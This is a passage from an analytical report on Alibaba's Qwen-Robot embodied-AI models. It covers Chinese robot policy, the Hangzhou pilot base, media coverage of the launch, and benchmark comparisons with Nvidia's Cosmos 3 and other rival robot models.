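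It had good reason to worry. In January 2026 the industry ministry counted more than 330 humanoid models that Chinese companies had released in 2025. By Counterpoint's figures, all the makers outside the world's top five together shipped about 3,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Even if the other 145 or so Chinese companies had made all of those, they would have shipped an average of about 20 each.

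Officials have since acted on the promise of shared facilities, and the June drive and the new standards may also help by rewarding robots that can do a job. But none of these measures forces a weak maker to close. Some could help keep one in business, since a company with no commercial customers can still sell a few robots to a training ground or use its computing power cheaply.

Local competition makes the problem hard for Beijing to fix. Every city that wants a robot industry has a reason to support a maker and build a centre, and no single city bears the consequences of having too many. Training grounds are starting to multiply as humanoids have. Hangzhou already had the national pilot base in one district when another, Qiantang, signed an agreement with Unitree and three other partners in autumn 2026 for a new base offering training, testing, certification and help for start-ups. The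 partners plan to open it by the Spring Festival of 2027.

### The National Pilot Base in Hangzhou

The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* ends with thanks to the National Pilot Base for Embodied Intelligence Applications for "the real-robot experimental environment and equipment". This is the best evidence of a direct link between Qwen-Robot and national policy.

The base is in Hangzhou's Binjiang district and officially opened on 16 May 2026, a month before Alibaba released the suite. It is part of a national scheme of pilot bases for different industries. Zhejiang Daily's *走出实验室，AI如何落地千行百业* (2026) reports that Zhejiang has six, including one for medicine and one for petrochemicals. The NDRC made a base for embodied AI one of its national AI tasks, and this is the only such base.

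The word "national" describes its status better than its ownership. Shi, Xia and Ying found the shareholders of the operating company in Unitree's prospectus:

| Shareholder | Stake |
|---|---|
| Hangzhou Hi-Tech innovation group (state-owned) | 50% |
| Hangzhou Data Group (state-owned) | 36% |
| Unitree | 10% |
| Transfar, a logistics company | 4% |

Local state companies therefore own 86% and have presumably put up most of the capital. Alibaba is not a shareholder. Press accounts give no budget for the base, so it's unclear how much public money it uses or whether Beijing contributes.

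By the summer the base had more than 140 robots practising in over 40 settings, including a kitchen, a warehouse and a dark imitation mine. It lends robots to start-ups free or at low cost, and offers low-cost computing and a public set of recordings made with Unitree's robots. It also arranges insurance for damage to robots and harm to other people, and invests in some of the companies it helps.

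One project was for a company that wanted robots to sort and carry storage boxes but could find neither a product to buy nor technical help. According to Dou, the base had Unitree supply the robots and the customer supply a sorting line, while its own engineers developed the system that connected them. The robots were still doing trial runs on a copy of the line when Dou visited in July.

The base could save small companies considerable money. In Xinhua's August report, the co-founder of a firm developing a robot kitchen says that starting from scratch could cost several million yuan in research, and that the base lets his team run a cheaper trial first. Chingmu, a motion-capture company at the base, says its orders roughly doubled to about 50 million yuan in the first half of 2026. The base may not have caused this increase, because a hundred new training grounds would need to buy motion-capture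 equipment.

There is little evidence of success so far. Shi Liwei (2026) reports in *把新技术变成好产品* that the base, Unitree and Hangzhou's power utility have put an inspection system into use, and that a robot dog for coal mines is in development. As with Alibaba's own demonstrations, there is no count of how often the robots fail.

### Alibaba's part in the base

Alibaba is one of the base's many tenants and partners. In *机器人训练缺场景？这个国家级中试基地“管够”！*, Ning Di, Jiang Yutong and colleagues (宁迪、蒋雨彤等, 2026) list DAMO Academy and Huawei among the technology companies that have moved in. Shi reports that DAMO and the base are jointly setting up an "accelerator" to help new products reach the market. DAMO is the laboratory that developed RynnBrain, so Alibaba has at least two robot teams with ties to the base.

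The base helped the Qwen team mainly with testing, as most of RobotManip's training data came from elsewhere. It provided robots and a place to use them, probably for some of the trials in which RobotManip stacked bowls and put blocks in drawers. The report doesn't specify which trials.

A month would have been a short time to set up such tests, but the team could have started before the opening. The kitchen developers had been working at the base since November 2025, and nearly 40 companies were there by the ceremony.

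This help was convenient for the Qwen team but hardly essential, because a company that spends about 50 billion yuan a quarter on equipment can buy a few robot arms. Still, a nearby test site with technicians and working robots may have saved the team some weeks, a useful saving in an eight-month project.

The base does not favour Alibaba over its rivals either. Its managers describe it as neutral and open to the whole country, and Huawei, which has a joint innovation centre there, plays at least as large a role as Alibaba. Yicai reports that the base held its first world-model launch in July 2026 with Huawei Cloud and Moxin. Moxin's model runs entirely on Chinese-made AI chips, which appeals to officials worried about American export controls. Alibaba had released its own world model nearby the month before.

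### Does policy lead companies or follow them?

Analysts outside China often describe embodied AI as a choice made by China's central government. CSET's *China's Embodied AI*, a Georgetown University study, describes a nationwide move towards AI that learns through a body, supported by national and local governments, and the large research centres that have appeared in coastal cities as a result. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls China's approach a "fundamentally different bet" from the American focus on language models.

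The order of events gives some support to the view that Alibaba was doing what its government had asked. The industry ministry called for robot brains built on large models in 2023. Hangzhou's humanoid-robot plan for 2024 to 2029 named Alibaba Cloud as one of the city's strengths and described its Qwen model as strong support for embodied AI. Alibaba bought into Unitree three months after embodied AI entered the work report. Caixin dates Alibaba Cloud's first investment in the field to September 2025, just after the AI Plus plan, and Alibaba didn't announce a Qwen robotics team until that October.

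Alibaba pays attention to the plans. In March 2026 its cloud business gave a presentation on AI for government, *数字政府2.0* (阿里云, 2026), which opens with the goals of the new five-year plan and then lists services that officials might buy. But the same slides weaken the case that policy had made robots a priority at Alibaba. Under "Physical AI", the example of a humanoid is Tesla's Optimus. Qwen-Robot, which launched three months later, isn't in the slides, so Alibaba's salespeople either didn't know about it or didn't think it worth mentioning.

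For the robot makers, government support seems to have followed progress the companies had already made. Before the ministry published its guidance in 2023, Unitree was selling robot dogs around the world and had shown its first full-size humanoid. Hangzhou's planners cited that humanoid as a reason to have a plan. Companies moved into the pilot base before it received its official plaque. Unitree was already profitable when state investors bought shares in its listing.

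Companies also help shape what officials do. Hangzhou's explanatory note records increasingly loud calls for support from robot companies, which had complained that existing policies were weak, and proposes stronger measures in response. The World Internet Conference (2025) lists the leaders to whom the robot maker Galbot has demonstrated or reported on its work, including the premier and the head of the NDRC. The list shows that planners were hearing from the industry, though not that Galbot changed anyone's mind. The Carnegie study also finds that private companies' achievements have become central to the government's strategy.

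For Alibaba, the second reading fits better. Google DeepMind, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence built the same kinds of model without Chinese policy to guide them, and Alibaba had commercial reasons to keep up. When Justin Lin announced the Qwen robotics team, he explained that models were learning to act as agents. Alibaba has also spent very little on robots compared with its data centres, as one would expect of a company trying out a promising field. Under real pressure from Beijing, it would probably have spent more and been less likely to let three laboratories duplicate one another's work.

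Policy probably affected the timing and publicity of Qwen-Robot's launch. The mention of embodied AI in the work report made it safer for managers to start robot projects and easier for investors to fund them, and a launch in June 2026 suited officials' priorities. These effects are hard to measure, and even Alibaba's managers may not know how much they mattered.

National policy influences humanoid makers much more strongly, because the state is a large customer as well as a supporter. If cities stopped building training grounds, many smaller makers would lose most of their sales, and the Qwen team would lose a place to test. Alibaba's larger interest is in supplying the computing that the training grounds and their tenants will need. It competes for that business mainly with Huawei, which sells its own chips and is already well established at the base in Alibaba's home city.

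## How TechRadar and other media described the launch

TechRadar's headline for *Look out Nvidia* presents the Qwen-Robot launch as a threat to Nvidia, with Alibaba trying to "strike ahead in agentic race", but the article is much more cautious. TechRadar acknowledges that the launch might not mean Alibaba is out-engineering Nvidia, and that nobody can assume either company's models are better without a direct comparison. It describes Nvidia as more of an "enabler" than a direct competitor, because Nvidia wants other companies to build robots on its hardware and software. It suggests that Alibaba may intend to build a similar ecosystem for Chinese robot companies.

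TechRadar argues more broadly that China no longer wants foreign chips, models or even open-source software, and would rather build its own "from the ground up". It says this could cost Nvidia billions of dollars in robotics revenue alone.

### Where "agentic" and "race" came from

The word "agentic" came from Alibaba's press release, published by Mid-East.Info, in which the company calls itself "a frontrunner in the agentic AI era". Alibaba had used nearly the same slogan three weeks earlier for products unrelated to robots. In *Model, AI infrastructure updates, AI-native platform and agent products released* (2026), Alibaba Cloud promised to prepare customers for "the agentic era" with new models, servers and software agents.

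The word "race" came from journalists and doesn't appear in Alibaba's release. Bloomberg Law had already written in October 2025 that Alibaba's new robotics team was joining a race to build AI-powered physical products. At the launch, Chen wrote of a global race in the South China Morning Post, and Jungco wrote of a "race to build the robotics software layer" for eWeek. TechRadar's phrase "agentic race" combines the journalists' word with Alibaba's term "agentic."

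Chinese outlets focused less on Nvidia. Li, writing for the financial site Wallstreetcn, describes Alibaba as extending the competition in large models from the digital world to the physical one, but doesn't name a foreign rival. Li is more concerned with whether robots can leave the laboratory and do paid work in unfamiliar places. Gasgoo's *Alibaba Launches Qwen-Robot Series Embodied AI Large Models*, written for the car industry, emphasises factory vehicles, in-car robots and self-driving. TechNode's *Alibaba unveils Qwen robot series with three foundation models for embodied AI* (2026) mostly lists what the models do.

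Some of the Chinese wording probably came from an Alibaba announcement too. Li and Gasgoo both call the suite the first "complete" family of embodied-AI models within Qwen, and both describe the three models as parts of one robot that can move, handle things and think.

TechRadar calls the Qwen-Robot models Alibaba's first for embodied AI, but this is wrong because DAMO Academy and Amap had both released robot models by February 2026. Alibaba makes the narrower claim that they are its first "Qwen-based" robotics models. Even that is doubtful, because DAMO had built RynnBrain on a Qwen model and the Qwen team had published Qwen-VLA in May. *Robostral Navigate* (2026), a July report on another navigation model, cites Qwen-VLA and RobotNav as separate works. It would have been accurate to call the release "Qwen's first suite for robots".

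### Is the suite agentic?

None of the three Qwen-Robot models is an agent on its own, because none plans a job and calls tools to do it. In the search for the green umbrella, the agent was a general-purpose Qwen model outside the suite, and RobotNav was its tool.

The Qwen team was more careful about this than Alibaba's publicists. Its launch post on X, copied by traeai (2026), calls the models a "low-level toolkit for general-purpose agentic systems". That description is good, though the team showed only RobotNav being used this way. In the press release, Alibaba presents a wider set of "physical agents" as a future plan.

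Chen makes the suite sound more unified than it is. She describes three interconnected layers, with RobotNav working "in tandem" with RobotWorld before RobotManip carries out the physical work. The technical reports don't describe a robot that works this way, though one could be built.

Alibaba has some reason to use the word "agentic", because Justin Lin set up the robotics team with agents in mind and RobotNav's interface was designed for an agent. The word describes what Alibaba hopes to build with these models fairly well, but it is a poor description of the models themselves, particularly RobotManip, which achieved the benchmark result that TechRadar reports.

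### Cosmos 3 and GR00T

TechRadar compares the suite with Cosmos 3, a family of models that Nvidia launched on 1 June 2026, fifteen days before Alibaba's release. Nvidia's technical report, *Cosmos 3* (2026), describes a model with two halves. The "reasoner" takes in text, pictures and video and outputs text. The "generator" starts from noise and refines it into pictures, video, sound or robot movements, using what the reasoner has processed.

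For robots, the important part is the link between video and movement. If $v_{t-1}$ and $v_t$ are successive moments in a video and $a_t$ is the movement between them, Cosmos 3 can work in three ways:

$$(v_{t-1}, a_t) \to v_t, \qquad (v_{t-1}, v_t) \to a_t, \qquad v_{t-1} \to (a_t, v_t)$$

The model can predict the result of a given movement or work out which movement produced a video. It can also control a robot by choosing a movement and predicting its result together.

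RobotWorld does only a version of the first, using a sentence instead of the numbers. Cosmos 3 is better suited to testing control models because a developer can give it the exact gripper movements.

Nvidia tested this on recordings from DROID, the public set of robot-arm data that the Qwen team also used. It gave the model a starting picture and 16 steps of gripper movement, and compared the next 16 frames of generated video with what the camera had really recorded. The score is

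$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{M^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

where MSE is the average squared error per pixel and $M$ is the largest value a pixel can have. The larger Cosmos 3 model scored 26.0 and Ctrl-World, a specialist model, scored 23.0. A difference of three points on this scale means roughly half the squared error. Sixteen frames is a short stretch, however, and small errors could add up over a whole task.

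| | Cosmos 3 | Qwen-RobotWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 1 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 |
| Parameters | 16 or 64 billion | About 27 billion |
| Describes actions by | Words or exact movements | Words |
| Produces | Text, pictures, video, sound, robot movements | Video |
| Released at launch | Weights, code and some data, under an open licence | A technical report, with no licence stated |

Nvidia also used far more computing to train Cosmos 3 than Alibaba seems to have used for at least part of its suite. Nvidia trained the 64-billion-parameter version on 4,096 of its GB200 chips, which together would take about 41 minutes to run the 2,816 chip-hours spent on the larger RobotNav. Each GB200 is also faster than the H100s the Qwen team used.

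GR00T, Nvidia's family of vision-language-action models, is aimed mainly at humanoids and is a closer match for RobotManip than Cosmos 3. Nvidia has offered GR00T N1.7 in early access with a commercial licence and has previewed a successor, N2, that combines control with prediction. Amap and Ant have also chosen to combine the two, but the Qwen team has not.

### Can anyone say who is ahead?

TechRadar is right that nobody has compared Cosmos 3 and Qwen-Robot directly. The Qwen team did compare RobotWorld with older versions of Cosmos on four benchmarks. RobotWorld won clearly on two and narrowly on the others, scoring 0.804 against 0.802 on PBench and 8.99 against 8.94 on WorldModelBench. The team also shows four tasks in which RobotWorld's videos follow the instructions better than those of Cosmos 2.5, but four selected examples are weak evidence.

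Nvidia reports Cosmos 3's results on PAIBench-G, which covers the same six subjects as PBench and also averages a score for picture quality with one for accuracy. The larger Cosmos 3 model scored 82.8 out of 100 when generating video from a picture, and RobotWorld's PBench score would be 80.4 on that scale. But both companies also tested Wan 2.6, Alibaba's general video model, and the Qwen team gave it 77.8 while Nvidia gave it 81.9. The 2.4-point gap between RobotWorld and Cosmos 3 means very little when the same model's score differs by about four points depending on who tests it.

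The available results don't favour one company throughout. Nvidia found that Wan 2.6 scored slightly higher than Cosmos 3 (60.7% against 58.4%) on RBench, a test of generated robot videos. Nvidia's model did better than DAMO's RynnBrain at answering questions about robots and physical scenes. RobotManip far outperformed GR00T N1.7 at controlling arms in the Qwen team's own simulated tests. TechRadar doesn't mention this last comparison.

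Nvidia's models also fail often. Nvidia tuned the smaller Cosmos 3 model to control a robot arm and tested it on RoboLab's 120 simulated tasks. With ordinary instructions, the tuned model succeeded 36.8% of the time, compared with 28.0% for π0.5 and 7.2% for Nvidia's own GR00T N1.6. With vaguer instructions, the tuned model's success rate fell to 20.6%.

### Nvidia's model is built on Alibaba's

The biggest problem with "Look out Nvidia" is that Nvidia's Cosmos 3 is built partly on Alibaba's models. Both versions that Nvidia released in June start from the weights of Qwen3-VL, the family of vision-language models that RobotNav is also built on. The generator also compresses video with an encoder from Wan 2.2, another open Alibaba model. Nvidia then did a great deal of its own training, which raised the average score on 17 tests of robotics questions from 48.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen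 model to 55.1 for the Cosmos model made from it.

Alibaba depends on Nvidia too. According to the *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report*, about 1,700 of the model's 2,400 hours of driving video came from an Nvidia dataset, although driving is a small part of the training. The team recorded all its indoor navigation video in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. It trained RobotNav on Nvidia chips and ran it on an Nvidia computer carried by a robot dog.

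The Qwen team used whatever worked, which is hard to reconcile with TechRadar's picture of a China that wants to build everything from the ground up. Some officials may want that, and T-Head's chips are a serious attempt at part of it.

TechRadar also writes of Nvidia's absence from China, which is too strong a claim for robotics. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 announcement (2026) names the Chinese carmaker Li Auto among the companies building on Cosmos. On the same day, Nvidia (2026) announced a humanoid design for university laboratories that combines a Unitree H2 Plus body with Nvidia's onboard computer and models. Nvidia has also listed AgiBot as an adopter of GR00T. These mentions don't show how much Chinese companies pay Nvidia, and a company Nvidia names may be using very little of its technology, but all three are among the best-known names in Chinese robotics and electric cars.

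Nvidia therefore competes with Alibaba in models, supplies it with tools and chips, and uses its open models. Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026) describes Nvidia as moving beyond chips to become a platform for physical AI. Nvidia can afford to give the models away if robot makers then buy its computers to run them. It argues that open models suit robotics because every robot and workplace needs its own version. TechRadar compares this plan with CUDA, the software that has helped tie AI developers to Nvidia's chips. The comparison is reasonable, but an openly licensed model is easier to move to another company's hardware than a program written for CUDA.

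If Alibaba threatens Nvidia's business, the threat is more likely to come from T-Head than from Qwen-Robot. A Chinese robot maker that chose RobotManip over GR00T might still run it on an Nvidia computer, whereas T-Head's chips would replace Nvidia's hardware.

TechRadar thinks Nvidia could lose billions in robotics. Most of that loss would also have to come from outside humanoids, because the humanoid market is still so small. Self-driving cars and the data centres that train robot models are bigger markets, so a loss of that size isn't absurd over a longer period.

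### "Exactly one benchmark"

TechRadar writes that Alibaba's scores are "self-reported from exactly one benchmark". Both parts of this are wrong.

TechRadar is referring to the RoboChallenge benchmark, whose own staff scored the attempts, so the result isn't self-reported. Li more accurately calls it a third-party evaluation, but doesn't mention Alibaba's stake in the company behind the benchmark.

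Alibaba also reported results on far more than one benchmark. The Qwen team tested RobotManip on eight simulated benchmarks, RobotWorld on four, and RobotNav on several that cover walking, searching, following people and driving. Most of these results are self-reported, so TechRadar could fairly have criticized nearly all of Alibaba's scores on those grounds, but not the one it picked.

Alibaba's release, by contrast, overstates the results, claiming "industry-leading performance across dozens" of benchmarks. "Dozens" is only a slight exaggeration, since the technical reports contain results from at least twenty. But the models didn't lead on all of them, and RobotNav did badly in a driving simulator. Gasgoo's readers in the car industry would have found that result useful.

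### The comparison with Android

Decrypt, a news site best known for covering cryptocurrency, compared Qwen-Robot with Android, the phone software that Google lets other companies install on their devices. A shared model could spare robot makers a lot of work, much as Android saved phone makers from writing their own operating systems.

The comparison to Android might fairly describe Alibaba's ambition, or what Qwen-Robot could become for small robot makers, but in June Qwen-Robot was a set of research models with a few pilot customers. Phone makers could use Android's code under a known licence, which Qwen-Robot didn't have at launch. Android also became hard to leave because so many apps depended on it, and nothing comparable yet ties a robot maker to RobotManip. The largest robot makers, Unitree and AgiBot, are already building their own models.

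Decrypt also wrongly described Alibaba as the only Chinese company to span chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Huawei designs Ascend chips, runs a large cloud business, develops the Pangu models and makes the software for its own phones. Baidu has Kunlun chips, a cloud service, the Ernie models, a search engine and maps. Alibaba has an unusually wide range of businesses, but other companies in China could try the same plan, and Huawei already works with robot companies at the pilot base in Hangzhou.

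### Who else is running

Alibaba's suite arrived after several similar releases and was soon followed by others.

| Date | Developer | Release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics, for controlling robots |
| July 2025 | ByteDance | GR-3, for controlling a two-armed robot |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini Robotics 1.5, with a separate planning model |
| January 2026 | Ant | LingBot-VLA |
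| February 2026 | DAMO Academy (Alibaba) | RynnBrain |
| April 2026 | Tencent | HY-Embodied-0.5, for understanding and planning physical tasks |
| 1 June 2026 | Nvidia | Cosmos 3 |
| 16 June 2026 | Qwen team (Alibaba) | Qwen-Robot Suite |
| July 2026 | Ant | LingBot-VLA 2.0 |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
| July 2026 | Amap (Alibaba) | ABot-N1, ABot-M0.5 and others |
| July 2026 | DAMO Academy (Alibaba) | RynnBrain 1.1 |

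If there is an "agentic race" in robotics, Google was ahead of Alibaba. Gemini Robotics 1.5 already paired a planning model, which could search the web and call other tools, with a second model that moved the robot. Alibaba demonstrated essentially the same arrangement with RobotNav nine months later, and Google had also applied it to robot arms. ByteDance and Tencent had also published robot models before the Qwen team. Jungco's description of Alibaba as joining a race is therefore more accurate than TechRadar's description of it as striking ahead.

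The list also leaves out competitors that don't make robot models. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have since done well in robot simulations without special training for robots, a possibility that none of the launch coverage mentioned.

### What "race" explains and what it hides

There is a good case for the word. Laboratories are releasing similar models within weeks of one another and advertising their positions on the same leaderboards, where first place doesn't last long. On 30 May 2026, Nvidia's Cosmos 3 control model led RoboArena, where people compare two models on real robots without knowing which is which. It had 1,870 points to 1,785 for a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI, but its score came from only 20 comparisons and the margin of uncertainty was larger than the lead. Spirit AI said in June that its own model had reached the top.

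Being early could also have lasting commercial value, because engineers who learn one company's tools and collect data in its format have a reason to keep using those tools. This would help explain why the Qwen team worked so fast and why Alibaba announced the suite while customers were only testing it.

The word "race" doesn't fit well, because a chip company, a robot maker and a cloud company have different goals and can all do well at once. Nvidia has even set up a "Cosmos Coalition" with Skild AI and Generalist, which make their own robot models.

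The word "race" also makes each company sound like a single competitor. Four of the releases in the table came from three different parts of Alibaba, which compete with one another about as much as they do with Google.

Alibaba and Nvidia use each other's published work, which is easy to miss when they are described as national rivals. Nvidia's Cosmos 3 would have been harder to build if Alibaba had not released Qwen3-VL, and Alibaba's RobotWorld would have had less to learn from without Nvidia's data and simulator. If either company stopped publishing its work to gain an advantage, the other would probably find it harder to build its next model.

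Finally, the race comparison emphasizes who is first, but a factory that buys a robot needs it to work nearly every time. Jungco comes closest to making this point when she writes that the harder test is making these systems reliable, governable and safe.
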